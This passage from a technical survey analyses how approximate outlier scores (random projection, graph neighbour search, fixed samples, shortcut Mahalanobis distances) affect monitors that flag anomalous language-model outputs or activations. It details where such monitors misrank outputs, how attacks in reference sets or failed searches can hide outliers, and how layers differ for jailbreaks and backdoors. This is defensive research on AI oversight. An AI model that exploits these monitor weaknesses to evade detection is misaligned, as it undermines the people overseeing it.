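‖x₀ − x₁‖² − ‖x₀ − x₂‖² = ⟨a, b⟩, with a = x₁ − x₂ and b = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₀

The sign of ⟨a, b⟩ shows which example is closer. Projecting onto m random perpendicular directions replaces a with Pa, the part of a that lies in those directions, so the projected order depends on the sign of ⟨Pa, b⟩. In an isotropic Gaussian cloud, a and b are independent. For any given a, both inner products are then Gaussian, with a correlation of ‖Pa‖/‖a‖. This ratio is close to √(m/d), because the m directions capture on average a share m/d of the squared length of a. By Sheppard's formula from the first section, the two orders agree with a probability of about

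1/2 + arcsin(√(m/d))/π

When m is much smaller than d, the expected Kendall's tau is close to (2/π)√(m/d). For d = 4,096 and m = 256, √(m/d) is 1/4, so tau is about 0.16 and about 58% of pairs keep their order.

| Dimensions kept, of 4,096 | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.08 | 54% |
| 256 | 0.16 | 58% |
| 1,024 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 2,048 | 0.50 | 75% |

Even with half of the dimensions, the projection reverses the order of a quarter of all pairs. Reaching a tau of 0.9 would take about 4,000 of the 4,096 dimensions.

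The same law holds for an outlier score that measures distance from the mean. If the mean is zero, the squared distances of two outputs differ by ⟨x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂⟩, which is again an inner product of independent Gaussian vectors. The approximate score has a correlation of 0.25 with the exact one, and the two share about 4% of their top 1% of outputs, compared with 1% by chance. This is slightly better than the previous section's search through 100,000 random directions, which reached a correlation of 0.18. The approximate score sums the squared coordinates from all 256 directions, whereas the search keeps only the most extreme.

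Finding the nearest neighbour after projection is harder than ordering a pair of candidates by distance. For a fixed number of candidates q, Sao proves that the chance of picking the true nearest neighbour tends to 1/q, the rate of a random guess, as m/d tends to zero. In a simulation with eight candidates and a projection from 10,000 dimensions to 20, the true nearest neighbour ranked first 13.7% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. With 1,000 candidates and m/d = 1/16, an approximation that Sao cites gives a chance of about 1%, ten times the rate of guessing.

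A projection can satisfy the lemma's bound without preserving the ranking. Sao projected 100 points from a million dimensions to 2,000. In 99% of trials, every squared distance stayed within 15% of its original value while the average tau was between -0.1 and 0.1.

Combining several random projections only partly recovers the original distances. *SUOD* (2020), a framework that speeds up large collections of outlier detectors, includes a random projection module on the grounds that projection preserves distances. By Sao's formula, averaging the squared distances from k independent Gaussian projections gives a correlation of √(km/(km + d + 2)) with the original squared distances. For a 4,096-dimensional vector, sixteen projections to 256 dimensions produce as many numbers as the original contains, but the correlation is only 0.71. The rows of a Gaussian matrix are not exactly perpendicular,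 which distorts the distances, whereas 4,096 perpendicular rows would preserve them exactly.

### Data with a few dominant directions

The figures so far assume an isotropic cloud, in which distances concentrate most strongly. For other clouds, the result depends on the effective dimension r from the first section, which Sao calls the effective rank. If the data vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, for example, r is 10. A random projection makes a relative error of √(2/m) in a squared distance whatever the data look like, while the squared distances themselves have a relative spread of √(2/r). The order therefore survives if r is much smaller than m. For a Gaussian matrix and Gaussian data, averaging over the choice of matrix, the correlation is exactly

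√( m / (m + r + 2) )

In the first section's example, the variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... through 4,096 directions, and the effective rank r is about 48. With m = 256 dimensions, the correlation is 0.91 instead of 0.24, tau is about 0.7, and roughly 85% of pairs keep their order. A correlation of 0.95 requires m to be about nine times r, or about 460 in this example. A developer can calculate r from the reference set before choosing m.

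If a few directions dominate, projecting onto those instead of random ones has a serious drawback for outlier detection, because it removes any deviation outside them. Sao proves that the leading m principal directions recover the most variance in squared distance of any m linear combinations. In the example, the top 256 recover 99.8% of it and give a tau of about 0.96. But suppose an output deviates by 5 in the 1,000th principal direction, where the standard deviation of ordinary points is 0.03. Its squared distance from the mean is about 34, compared with about 9 for an ordinary point. A random projection gives 34 with an error of about 3, but a projection onto the top 256 directions gives about 6 for both the outlier and ordinary points, which hides the outlier completely.

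A low effective rank does not make the Mahalanobis distance easier to approximate, because the distance gives all directions equal weight. For Gaussian data that vary in all 4,096 directions, any 256 linear combinations, random or learned, can explain at most 256/4,096, or about 6%, of the variance in the squared Mahalanobis distance.

### Outliers with a wide margin

Sao's results on order describe ordinary points from a single Gaussian cloud, with no planted outliers. The outputs that matter most for monitoring lie far outside that cloud, and the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma can give a useful guarantee for those. The vector of length 128 from the first section has four times the squared distance from the mean of a typical point. Their order is therefore guaranteed if ε is below (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6, which takes about 430 dimensions for a million points. The margin is narrower for a k-nearest-neighbour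 score, because the squared distance from this vector to a typical reference example is only 2.5 times that between two ordinary points. In that case ε must be below 0.43, which takes roughly 850 dimensions.

These are worst-case requirements, and 256 dimensions are enough to make such an outlier stand out. If the score is the distance from the mean, an output needs a length of about 73 for an even chance of ranking in the top 0.1% after projection, compared with 66 for the exact score and 83 for the search through 100,000 directions. The projected score is likely to miss outputs with lengths between 66 and 73, which are clear outliers under the exact score, because the projection mixes them with ordinary text.

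Aouf and Park, in *Approximate document outlier detection using Random Spectral Projection*, tested projections on text with planted outliers. They represented each document by its weighted word counts, with one dimension per distinct word, and scored it by its similarity to its neighbours. They planted ten medical abstracts among about 1,400 aerodynamics documents, and ten aerodynamics documents among about 1,460 information science abstracts. Average precision is 1 if all ten planted documents rank first. Without projection, it was 0.92 for the first collection and 0.48 for the second. After projection to between 32 and 2,048 dimensions, average precision mostly rose with the number of dimensions. Randomly chosen Fourier coefficients of the word vector did better than a plain random projection, and the difference was significant for the medical abstracts.

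Aouf and Park estimated that exact scoring of 56,930 documents with 82,295 distinct words would take 3.4 years, while a projection to 512 dimensions cut the time to 2.6 days. But the projected collection took up 222 megabytes, compared with 84 for the original, because projection replaces word-count vectors, which are almost entirely zeros, with vectors that are not.

### Projection as a filter for neighbours

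A monitor can also use the projection only to shorten the list of candidates and then measure the remaining distances exactly. De Vries, Chawla and Houle (2010) introduced such a method, called projection-indexed nearest neighbours (PINN), in *Finding local anomalies in very high dimensional space*. They designed it for the local outlier factor, a score that compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbours. A point in a sparse region gets a high score only if its neighbours are in much denser regions. Computing the score requires finding the k nearest neighbours of every point, which takes most of the time.

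PINN works in four steps:

1. Project all points to m random dimensions.
2. For each point, use an index in the smaller space to find more than k neighbours.
3. Measure the distances to these candidates in the original space and keep the k closest.
4. Compute the local outlier factor from those k distances.

The third step removes the projection's error from every distance used in the score. A true neighbour may still be missing from the list, in which case a more distant point takes its place and the k-nearest-neighbour distance is too large.

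The required list length depends on the effective rank. In an isotropic Gaussian cloud with a million reference vectors, d = 4,096 and m = 256, a typical member of the true ten nearest neighbours ranks around 130,000th after projection, and a list long enough to include it saves little computation. PINN therefore relies on data with far fewer effective dimensions than coordinates. De Vries and colleagues make the same assumption and show that projection preserves the density of the data's intrinsic manifold, the lower-dimensional surface on which the points lie. This supports the densities behind the score, but projection can still change the order of points with similar scores.

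De Vries and colleagues tested PINN on real data with up to 300,000 points and 102,600 dimensions. PINN approximated the local outlier factor better than computing it directly in a random projection or in the leading principal directions. Their longer article, *Density-preserving projections for large-scale local anomaly detection* (de Vries, Chawla and Houle, 2012), also reports advantages over a specialised index for high-dimensional data. ELKI's *Class PINN* documents an open-source implementation.

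### Angles instead of distances

Angle-based scores rely on the observation that a point in the middle of the data has other points all around it, while an outlier has them all in roughly the same direction. The score for a point x is the variance, over all pairs of reference examples, of the angle at x between the lines to the two examples. A low variance marks an outlier. Computing the score exactly for n points requires about n³/2 angles, or 500 billion for 10,000 points.

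Pham and Pagh (2012), in *A Near-linear Time Approximation Algorithm for Angle-based Outlier Detection*, use random projection to avoid going through every pair of examples. If two examples form an angle θ at x, x falls between them along a random direction with probability θ/π. Sorting all points along that direction shows how many examples lie on each side of x, and the product of those two counts is the number of pairs that x separates. Averaging over many directions gives an estimate of the mean angle. The variance also requires the mean squared angle, which follows from the number of pairs that x separates in both of two directions. Pham and Pagh estimate that number with a sketch, a short random summary of a long list. The running time is nearly proportional to n, and they prove a bound on the quality of the estimate.

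Such a bound preserves the ranking only if the variances differ by more than the error, and in high dimensions they differ very little. In a 4,096-dimensional isotropic Gaussian cloud, the angles at an ordinary point are almost all close to 60 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 degrees. At the outlier of length 128, they are close to 37 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 degrees. The two variances are 0.00014 and 0.00005 square radians, so an error of 0.0001 in the estimate can be enough to misrank even this outlier, and the variances of ordinary points are even closer together.

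The mean angle separates the two much more clearly, at 60 degrees against 37. Pham's *L1-Depth Revisited* proposes a score of this kind. It averages arrows of length 1 drawn from x towards each reference example. For an outlier, the arrows nearly all point the same way, so their average is almost 1 long, while in the middle of the data they cancel. The square of this length is essentially the average cosine of the angles at x, but it requires only n arrows instead of n²/2 pairs. Pham found that a random sample of √n examples often gave very competitive accuracy. With a million reference examples, that is 1,000 arrows and about 4 million multiplications. For the isotropic cloud, the sampled score has a correlation above 0.99 with the full one. Sampling examples keeps all 4,096 coordinates, so it preserves the small differences in length that a projection to 256 dimensions loses.

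### Sketched scores for groups of outliers

Some outliers look ordinary one at a time and stand out only as a group. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, designed a score for this case, in which a share of the data has shifted in a few common directions. If Σ is the covariance of the whole sample, outliers included, and ‖Σ‖ is its largest variance in any direction, the score is

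s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ U (x − μ), with U proportional to exp(αΣ/‖Σ‖)

The matrix exponential keeps the principal directions of Σ and gives exponentially more weight to those with more variance. With α = 0, all directions count equally and the score is the squared distance from the mean. With very large α, only the direction of greatest variance counts. Dong and colleagues recommend α = 4.

One of their synthetic settings shows why this helps. In 128 dimensions, a fifth of the points are outliers, spread over six directions at a distance of about 5.5 from the mean. Ordinary points are about 11.3 from the mean, so a plain distance score ranks the outliers as the most central points. But the outliers more than double the variance in their six directions, and with α = 4 each of those directions gets nine times the weight of any other direction. Before normalisation, outliers score about 1,640, while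 ordinary points average 1,050 with a standard deviation of 210.

Computing U exactly requires a d × d matrix. Dong and colleagues avoid this by replacing the exponential with a polynomial and multiplying it by a random projection with about log n rows. The approximate score is the squared length of the resulting short vector. With high probability, every approximate score is within a factor of 1.1 of the exact one, and the running time is nearly proportional to the size of the dataset.

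This guarantees the order of two points only if one exact score is more than 1.21 times the other. In the example, an outlier scores 1.56 times as much as an average ordinary point, so the guarantee covers their order. But about 8% of ordinary points score above 1,350, and the guarantee does not settle their order relative to the outliers. Estimating the mean, the main purpose of the method, doesn't require a ranking. The algorithm repeatedly reduces the weight of points with high scores, and the proof only requires the corrupted points to account for most of the total score, which they still do with errors of 10%.

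Dong and colleagues tested the approximate scores on synthetic data with 128 and 8,192 dimensions. The scores separated planted outliers better than the distance from the mean or the single direction of greatest variance. These tests measured how well the scores found the outliers, but a score can find outliers well and still rank ordinary points in the wrong order. The method also works best after rescaling makes the ordinary data roughly isotropic, but random projection preserves the order of ordinary points least well in such data.

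The simpler scores did better on InternetAds, a standard test dataset whose outliers lie far from their nearest neighbours. The k-nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.855 and the distance from the mean had 0.723, compared with 0.626 for Dong and colleagues' score.

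## Approximate neighbour search and smaller reference sets

A k-nearest-neighbour score depends on only a few reference examples, but finding them by scanning a million examples requires a million distance calculations. Random projection reduces the computation needed for each distance. Approximate indexes and subsampling instead keep all 4,096 coordinates and measure fewer distances. An approximate index follows links between similar reference examples until it reaches the ones near the output. Subsampling compares every output with the same small random sample of the reference set.

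Both methods compute each distance exactly, so errors come only from the reference examples they skip. Skipping half of an output's true neighbours often changes its score very little, and in one set of experiments, scoring against a sample of 20 examples detected outliers better than scoring against the full dataset. The most serious error occurs when a search ends in the wrong part of the reference set, because this can give an ordinary output one of the highest scores.

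### How a graph search works

In low dimensions, tree indexes find the exact neighbours without a full scan. *Good and Bad Neighborhood Approximations for Outlier Detection Ensembles* (Kirner, Schubert and Zimek, 2017) timed two of them. With 475,000 points in two dimensions, the faster tree was more than 200 times faster than a full scan. With 75,000 points in 27 dimensions, the same tree saved only a quarter of the time, and the other tree took twice as long as the full scan. Systems that search vectors with many more dimensions therefore usually use approximate neighbours.

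The most popular approximate index is the hierarchical navigable small world graph (HNSW), which Malkov and Yashunin introduced in 2016. Every reference vector is a node with links to a few dozen others, mostly close ones. The bottom layer of the graph contains all nodes, and each layer above it contains a much smaller random selection. Chatzakis, Papakonstantinou and Palpanas (2026), in *DARTH*, describe the search, which has four steps:

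1. Start at a fixed node in the top layer. Measure the distance from the output to every linked node, move to the closest, and repeat until no link leads closer.
2. Continue from the same node one layer down, until the search reaches the bottom layer.
3. In the bottom layer, keep a list of the closest nodes found so far, up to a maximum number called ef. Take the closest node on the list whose links the search has not yet followed, measure the distances to its linked nodes, and add those that belong on the list.
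4. Stop after following the links of every node on the list, and return the k closest.

The setting ef controls the search effort. With ef = 1, the search stops at the first node with no link to a node closer to the query, even if much closer examples lie beyond a gap. A larger ef lets the search continue through nodes that are farther away than the best one found so far, so it can get around the gap. *Distribution-Aware Exploration for Adaptive HNSW Search* (Zhang and Miller, 2025) reports default ef values of 16 in the search library Faiss and 40 in pgvector, an extension for the PostgreSQL database.

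With ef = 200 and 32 links per node, a search that follows the links of about 200 nodes computes at most about 6,400 distances. In 4,096 dimensions this takes 26 million multiplications, about 1/160 of a full scan of a million examples and one and a half times as many as a Mahalanobis distance. The index needs more memory than a full scan, because it stores the links as well as the complete vectors. Zhang and Miller's index for 8.8 million text embeddings occupied 52 gigabytes, nearly all for the vectors, and took about half an hour to build.

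Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2025), in *Down with the Hierarchy*, compared HNSW with a search of its bottom layer alone on 13 standard datasets and found practically the same speed and accuracy in high dimensions. They attribute this to hubs, vectors that are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. Searches pass through these hubs early on, much as they would pass through the upper layers.

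### Missed neighbours raise the score

Neighbour recall is the share of the true k nearest neighbours that a search finds. As with PINN, more distant examples replace any neighbours the search misses, so the approximate k-nearest-neighbour score can be too high but never too low. This also holds for the variant that averages the distances to all k neighbours.

How much the score rises depends on the distance to the replacements, as in this example with k = 4:

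| Output | Distances to the closest reference examples | Missed | Neighbour recall | Exact score | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, common topic | 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.4, 5.5, … | 5.1 and 5.3 | 50% | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Harmless, rare language | 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 9.0, … | 5.1 | 75% | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| Attack | 8.0, 8.1, 8.2, 8.3, 8.4, … | none | 100% | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The search misses half of the first output's neighbours, but many other examples are almost as close, so its score rises by only 4%. The second output has only four similar examples in the reference set. Missing one of them moves it from an ordinary score to the top of the ranking, above the attack, even though its neighbour recall is higher than the first output's.

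Missing half of the neighbours at random is also harmless in a large, uniform reference set. Among a million examples from the isotropic Gaussian cloud in 4,096 dimensions, the tenth-nearest to a typical output is at a distance of about 86.83, and the twentieth is at about 86.96. If the search misses each neighbour with a probability of one half, the score for k = 10 rises by about 0.13, while the scores of ordinary outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.5. Since the increase is similar for all outputs, the correlation with the exact score is still about 0.99. This calculation assumes that misses are random, but a real search can also miss all of an output's neighbours at once if it never reaches the part of the graph that contains them.

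Developers are more likely to set the alarm threshold from the approximate scores of ordinary conversations than from exact scores. Failed searches among those conversations then raise the threshold, and real outliers can fall below it. If the threshold were based on exact scores instead, approximate search could cause false alarms but could never make the monitor miss an outlier that the exact score would have flagged.

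### The local outlier factor can err in both directions

*LUNAR* (2021) gives the formulas for the local outlier factor, the density-based score from the previous section. They start from the reachability distance between a point x and a neighbour y. This is the ordinary distance, unless y's own k-th neighbour is farther away than x:

reach(x, y) = max{ k-dist(y), ‖x − y‖ }

Here k-dist(y) is the distance from y to its k-th nearest neighbour. The density around x is the inverse of the average reachability distance to its k nearest neighbours:

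lrd(x) = k / Σ reach(x, y)

The local outlier factor is the average density around those neighbours, divided by the density around x:

LOF(x) = (1/k) Σ lrd(y) / lrd(x)

A value near 1 means that x lies in a region about as dense as its neighbours' regions, and a much higher value marks an outlier. Comparing x with its neighbours accounts for differences in density between clusters, since a distance of 1.0 from the nearest examples may be normal in a loose cluster but very unusual next to a tight one.

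When the search misses some of the true neighbours of an output x, the density around x looks lower, which raises the local outlier factor. But the replacements may come from a sparser region, and then the average density around the neighbours falls too, which lowers the factor. Suppose x lies 1.0 from the members of a tight cluster, whose k-th neighbours are 0.5 away. The density around x is 1, the density around its neighbours is 2, and the factor is 2. If the search instead finds only members of a loose cluster, 1.1 away from x, whose k-th neighbours are 2 away, the reachability distances are all 2 and the densities are all 0.5. The factor is then 1, the value for an ordinary point, although the neighbours found are only 10% farther from x than the true ones.

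### When rough neighbourhoods work better

Kirner and colleagues argue that high neighbour recall is the wrong goal for outlier detection. They reason that the "exact" score only roughly approximates some property of the data, and that an approximate score with the right bias may separate outliers better. They tested this with the local outlier factor on the 27-dimensional dataset mentioned above, which contains colour histograms of photographed objects. They ran three approximate searches 25 times each, for every k from 1 to 20, with settings that favoured speed over precision. Then they combined the scores from the runs and compared the result with the exact local outlier factor.

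| Search method | How it finds neighbours | Neighbour recall | Detection after combining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-order curve | Sorts all points along a curve that winds through the space and compares those close together on it | about one third | better than exact |
| Locality-sensitive hashing | Uses random projections to sort points into buckets and compares those in the same bucket | over 90% | slightly worse than exact |
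| NN-Descent | Starts with random neighbours and repeatedly checks the neighbours' neighbours | up to about 40% | no better than exact |

The method with the highest recall did not detect outliers best. Kirner and colleagues attribute this to where the curve loses neighbours. A neighbour lost inside a cluster is replaced by one almost as close, but a neighbour lost around an outlier is replaced by one much farther away, so the outlier's estimated density falls more and the gap to ordinary points widens. Hashing and NN-Descent do not have this bias. Kirner and colleagues add that a method could in theory detect every outlier with zero neighbour recall. For example, a search that always returned the 11th to 20th neighbours instead of the first ten would have zero recall, but its score would be the exact distance to the 20th neighbour.

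These results come from a single dataset with far fewer dimensions than activations have, and Kirner and colleagues call them preliminary. They also found the improvement after combining many varied runs, so part of it may come from averaging. A monitor that runs one search per output would not gain that part of the improvement.

Okkels and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of scoring outliers with HNSW. "Blackbox" methods use the index only to look up neighbours, while "whitebox" methods use its internal structure, a distinction that *Randomized PCA Forest for Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (2025) also uses. The k-nearest-neighbour score and the local outlier factor gave robust detection when computed from the neighbours that HNSW returned, even when those neighbours were far from the exact ones. Scores taken directly from the graph's links varied much more in quality, probably because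 the links are chosen to help searches move through the graph. When graph indexes of this kind choose links for a node, they discard candidates close to one already chosen, so the remaining links are not simply the node's nearest neighbours, and their lengths measure density poorly.

### Scoring against a small sample

Sugiyama and Borgwardt (2013), in *Rapid Distance-Based Outlier Detection via Sampling*, proposed a much simpler method. It draws a random sample of the data once and scores each point by its distance to the nearest member of the sample. They used a sample of 20 points, whatever the size of the dataset.

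They compared this with the exact distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour and five other kinds of detector. The 16 datasets, two of them synthetic, had up to 10 million points and up to 1,000 dimensions. With a sample of 20, the method reached a mean average precision of 0.534, against 0.453 for the exact distance, and did better on 11 datasets and worse on three. On the Record dataset, which has 5.7 million points, it took four seconds, while the exact method took 42 days. The local outlier factor did not finish within two months on the three largest datasets.

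The size of the improvement depends heavily on the Record dataset. There the exact score had an average precision of 0.002, below the 0.004 expected from random guessing, while the sample reached 0.933. Without Record, the sample averages 0.508 and the exact score 0.483, so the sample's advantage falls from 0.081 to 0.025.

The most plausible explanation is that the 20,887 outliers in Record lower each other's exact scores, since an outlier gets a low score when its five nearest neighbours are also outliers. A random sample of 20 points contains none of these outliers 93% of the time, so an outlier's nearest sampled point is almost always an ordinary one and far away.

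Sugiyama and Borgwardt's theory is based on this effect. Consider an outlier and an ordinary cluster less than δ across. Let α be the share of all points that are more than δ away from the outlier, and β the share of points outside the cluster. The outlier outranks the entire cluster if the sample of s points contains at least one member of the cluster and nothing within δ of the outlier. They show that the probability of outranking the cluster is at least

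αˢ (1 − βˢ)

A larger sample is more likely to include a point from the cluster, but also more likely to include one close to the outlier. With α = 0.99 and β = 0.5, the bound peaks at 0.93 when s = 6 and falls to 0.37 at s = 100.

A monitor gains less from this effect, because its reference set is supposed to contain only ordinary examples. If it does, nothing in the set lies close to a real outlier, α is 1, and the bound only rises with the size of the sample. The monitor benefits more if the developer collects reference examples from live traffic that includes undetected attacks. If a reference set of a million contained a thousand copies of the same attack, every further copy would get a low exact score, but a sample of 20 from the set would have a 98% chance of containing none of the thousand.

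The sample must stay the same for all outputs. Sugiyama and Borgwardt also tested an older method that draws a new sample for every point, and its mean average precision was only 0.410. They found that fixed samples worked better at every sample size from 5 to 1,000. With a new sample each time, two points may rank differently just because one happened to be compared with closer examples.

For the isotropic Gaussian cloud in 4,096 dimensions, one can estimate how well a fixed sample reproduces the exact score, here the distance to the tenth-nearest of a million reference examples:

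| Approximate score | Multiplications per output | Correlation with the exact score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest of 20 sampled examples | 82,000 | about 0.75 |
| Tenth-nearest of 1,000 sampled examples | 4.1 million | about 0.97 |
| Tenth-nearest found by HNSW, with half of the neighbours missed at random | up to 26 million | about 0.99 |

A thousand examples are enough here because the cloud has no small groups, but real conversations do have them. If 0.1% of the reference set is in a certain language, the full set of a million contains 1,000 such examples, but a random sample of 1,000 contains one on average and none 37% of the time. With k = 10, the score of an output in this language then depends almost entirely on examples in other languages. A graph search may cause this error for an occasional output, but sampling causes it for every output in the group. A developer could reduce the problem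 by sampling separately from each known group, though this doesn't help with groups the developer hasn't thought of.

### What average recall hides

Developers usually raise the effort setting until the average neighbour recall on a set of test queries reaches a target such as 0.9 or 0.99. (A query is the vector whose neighbours the index looks for, which in a monitor is the output.) This average can hide queries for which the index finds none of the true neighbours. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robustness*, tuned two indexes to an average recall of 0.9 for the ten nearest neighbours on MSMARCO, a collection of questions and text passages. ScaNN, which divides the vectors into clusters and searches those closest to the query, found none of the ten neighbours for 0.9% of the queries. DiskANN, a graph index, found none for 4.8%. In their wider comparison, recall generally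 varied more across queries for graph indexes than for cluster-based ones.

If a monitor flags 1% of outputs and the search fails badly on 4.8% of ordinary ones, there are almost five times as many failures as flags, and the failures could take up every flag. Whether they do depends on how far away the returned examples are, which neighbour recall does not measure. Chatzakis and colleagues recommend the relative distance error, which is how much farther away the returned neighbours are than the true ones, as a more detailed measure of search quality. It is also more relevant to a k-nearest-neighbour score, because the score is calculated from those distances.

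Indyk and Xu (2023), in *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations*, constructed datasets on which graph searches fail badly. The points lie in a plane, so the failures are not caused by high dimension. In the version for DiskANN, 80% of the points form a large grid far from the query, and two smaller grids contain 10% each. The query's five nearest neighbours lie outside these grids, and the search must pass through the second small grid to reach them. But every point in the first small grid is closer to the query than any point in the second, so the search works through the whole first grid before it tries the second. If its candidate list is too short to hold the first grid, the search stops before it reaches the second.

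The true neighbours in this example are at a distance of about 0.41, in units of the distance between the grids and the centre of the layout. The closest points in the first grid are at 0.60, so a k-nearest-neighbour score based on those points would be about 45% too high. Indyk and Xu ran ten graph-based algorithms on such datasets, with up to two million points and a list as long as 10% of the dataset. The average recall for the five nearest neighbours was 0.1 for HNSW and 0.42 for the best of the ten.

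One variant of DiskANN, which compares every point with every other when it builds the graph, is guaranteed to quickly find a neighbour at most about (α + 1)/(α − 1) times as far away as the nearest one, where α is a setting for how many links to keep. With the usual α = 2, this factor is 3, so the guarantee is far too loose to rank outputs whose distances differ by a few percent. Building the graph also took several hundred hours for more than 100,000 points. Indyk and Xu stress that their examples do not contradict the good results on standard benchmarks. They leave open whether an adversary could find queries with the same effect on real data.

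### Unusual queries

An unusual output is an out-of-distribution query, and graph searches do worse on those. Zhang and Miller searched the same 30 million image embeddings with image queries and text queries. At the same setting, average recall was close to 0.95 for the image queries and about 0.8 for the text queries. Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, tuned several indexes to an average recall of 0.99 for the 100 nearest neighbours. Between 5% and 19% of ordinary queries fell below 0.99. When they tuned the indexes on the stored vectors alone, without examples of real queries, between 51% and 99.6% of out-of-distribution queries fell below it.

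The effect on outlier detection is smaller than these figures suggest. A query's recall falls below 0.99 if the search misses just two of its 100 neighbours, which hardly changes a k-nearest-neighbour score. Low recall on outliers does little harm by itself, since it can only raise their scores. Failed searches for ordinary outputs do more harm, because they raise those outputs' scores and can rank them above the outliers. With the local outlier factor, however, poor recall on an unusual output can lower its score. None of these experiments used the activations of a language model, and the gap between images and texts may be larger or smaller than the gap between harmless and harmful answers.

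Recall can also decline after deployment. Loh and Lee replaced 10% of the stored vectors five times without retuning the index. For one cluster-based index, the share of queries with recall below 0.99 rose from 13.5% to 22.3%. A developer who regularly updates the reference set would have to measure recall again after each update.

### Adjusting the effort to each output

Some newer methods do more computation for difficult queries than for easy ones. DARTH, the method of Chatzakis and colleagues, uses a small trained model to estimate recall during the search and stops when the estimate reaches the target. On 100 million image embeddings with a target recall of 0.95, a fixed ef left 21% of queries below the target, and the worst query had a recall of 0.55. With DARTH, 13% were below the target and none had a recall below 0.80.

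DARTH can only stop a search early, so its recall cannot exceed that of the underlying index. When Chatzakis and colleagues added random noise to the queries, DARTH's recall stayed close to the target of 0.90 until the noise was so strong that even the full HNSW search missed the target. DARTH's recall estimates were also less accurate for out-of-distribution queries, explaining 54% of the variance in true recall instead of nearly 90%.

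Zhang and Miller's method, Ada-ef, chooses ef early in the search. It measures the distances to the nodes within two links of its starting point in the bottom layer. It then uses the mean and covariance of the stored vectors to estimate how the distances from this query to the whole dataset are distributed. If few of the measured distances are among the smallest in that distribution, the query is probably difficult and gets a larger ef. Ada-ef improved recall for the hardest queries, including texts used to search for images. In the same tests, DARTH reached its target on only five of eight datasets, although Chatzakis and colleagues had reported that it always did on theirs. Ada-ef doesn't currently work with Euclidean distance, so a monitor using it would have to base its score on cosine similarity or inner products.

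Neither method can prove that a particular search succeeded. Loh and Lee point out that measuring the returned distances exactly cannot reveal a missed neighbour, because the search never compared the query with it. Their method, PQR-Search, therefore checks the whole reference set, but mostly with short codes. It rotates the vectors at random and stores one bit per coordinate. It uses these codes to rule out nearly all examples as too distant, and measures exact distances only for the rest. The user chooses a target recall and a maximum probability of falling short of it, and the guarantee holds for each query, including out-of-distribution ones. The method missed its target in 45 of about 4.2 million test searches.

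For single queries, PQR-Search took on average 2.5 times as long as HNSW tuned to an average recall of 0.99. With many queries at once, it was 26 times as fast as a full scan. Its guarantee requires that the queries do not depend on the random rotation, so a developer who expects deliberate attacks has to keep the rotation secret. For the k-nearest-neighbour score, an option that takes less compute is to run an exact search afterwards for the few outputs with the highest scores, which removes the false alarms caused by failed searches.

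## Mahalanobis distance on model activations and its shortcuts

The Mahalanobis distance requires no neighbour search, and its 17 million multiplications per output are few enough for most monitors. Developers approximate the covariance matrix by estimating it from a limited number of examples, keeping only part of it, or leaving out the correlations between coordinates. Each of these shortcuts can make the ranking of ordinary outputs nearly random. Their effect on an outlier depends on the directions in which it deviates.

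### Fitting the distance

Fitting the score to a language model takes four steps, and the fifth scores a new output:

1. Run the model on the reference conversations and record the activations at one layer.
2. Reduce each conversation to a single vector, for example by averaging over its tokens or by keeping only the last token.
3. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these vectors.
4. Invert Σ and store the result, which takes up 67 megabytes for 4,096 dimensions.
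5. Reduce each new output to a vector in the same way and compute its squared Mahalanobis distance from μ.

With 85,000 examples, the third step takes about 1.4 trillion multiplications, fewer than the model needs to generate one 500-token answer. The developer does this step only once.

Monitors differ in which layers they use, and Feng and colleagues use only the last. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) reports preliminary evidence that the best layer depends on the threat. Anomalies were largest in early layers for jailbreaks, in middle layers for instructions hidden in a document, and mostly in later layers for backdoors (behaviour that training has tied to a secret trigger). The paper's monitor therefore scores every layer. *TrajGuard* (2026) describes another jailbreak monitor, which uses eight selected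 layers.

The developer must set the alarm threshold on conversations that were not used to estimate the covariance. Each reference example pulls the estimate towards itself, so its own distance comes out too small. For Gaussian data with d = 4,096 and n = 85,000 reference examples, the typical distance is 64.0 for those examples and 65.6 for new ordinary outputs. That difference is about two standard deviations, so a threshold that 1% of the reference examples exceed would flag about half of all new ordinary outputs. With 5,000 reference examples, the typical distances are 64 for those examples and 150 for new ordinary outputs. Min and colleagues have only 200 examples and cannot spare any for a separate set, so they leave out one example at a time, refit the last stage of their score, and score the example they left out.

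### How the shortcuts change the order

For Gaussian data, one formula covers all three shortcuts. Let z be the vector after rescaling and decorrelating, so that its coordinates are independent standard Gaussian numbers and the exact squared distance is z₁² + … + z_d². Each shortcut replaces this with a weighted sum, a₁z₁² + … + a_dz_d², along some set of perpendicular directions. Each squared coordinate has variance 2, so the correlation between the two sums is

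ρ = Σ aᵢ / √( d Σ aᵢ² )

This is the average weight divided by the root mean square weight. It equals 1 if all weights are the same, and falls as they become more uneven.

**Too few examples.** A sample covariance matrix overstates the variance in some directions and understates it in others, and inverting the matrix magnifies the second kind of error. Random matrix theory gives an average weight of 1/(1 − d/n) and an average squared weight of 1/(1 − d/n)³ when d and n are large. The correlation is therefore

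ρ ≈ √(1 − d/n)

With d = 4,096 and n = 5,000, the correlation is only 0.43. Kendall's tau is 0.28, and about 10% of the examples in the top 1% on one score are also in the top 1% on the other. With n = 85,000, the correlation is 0.98 and the overlap is about 77%. A correlation of 0.95 requires about ten times as many examples as dimensions. Feng and colleagues have 85,164 training conversations but fit the Gaussian only to the safe ones. If half were safe, the correlation would be about 0.95 in 4,096 dimensions.

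**Only the leading components.** Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the data vary most. Keeping m of them gives m weights of 1 and d − m weights of 0, so

ρ = √(m/d)

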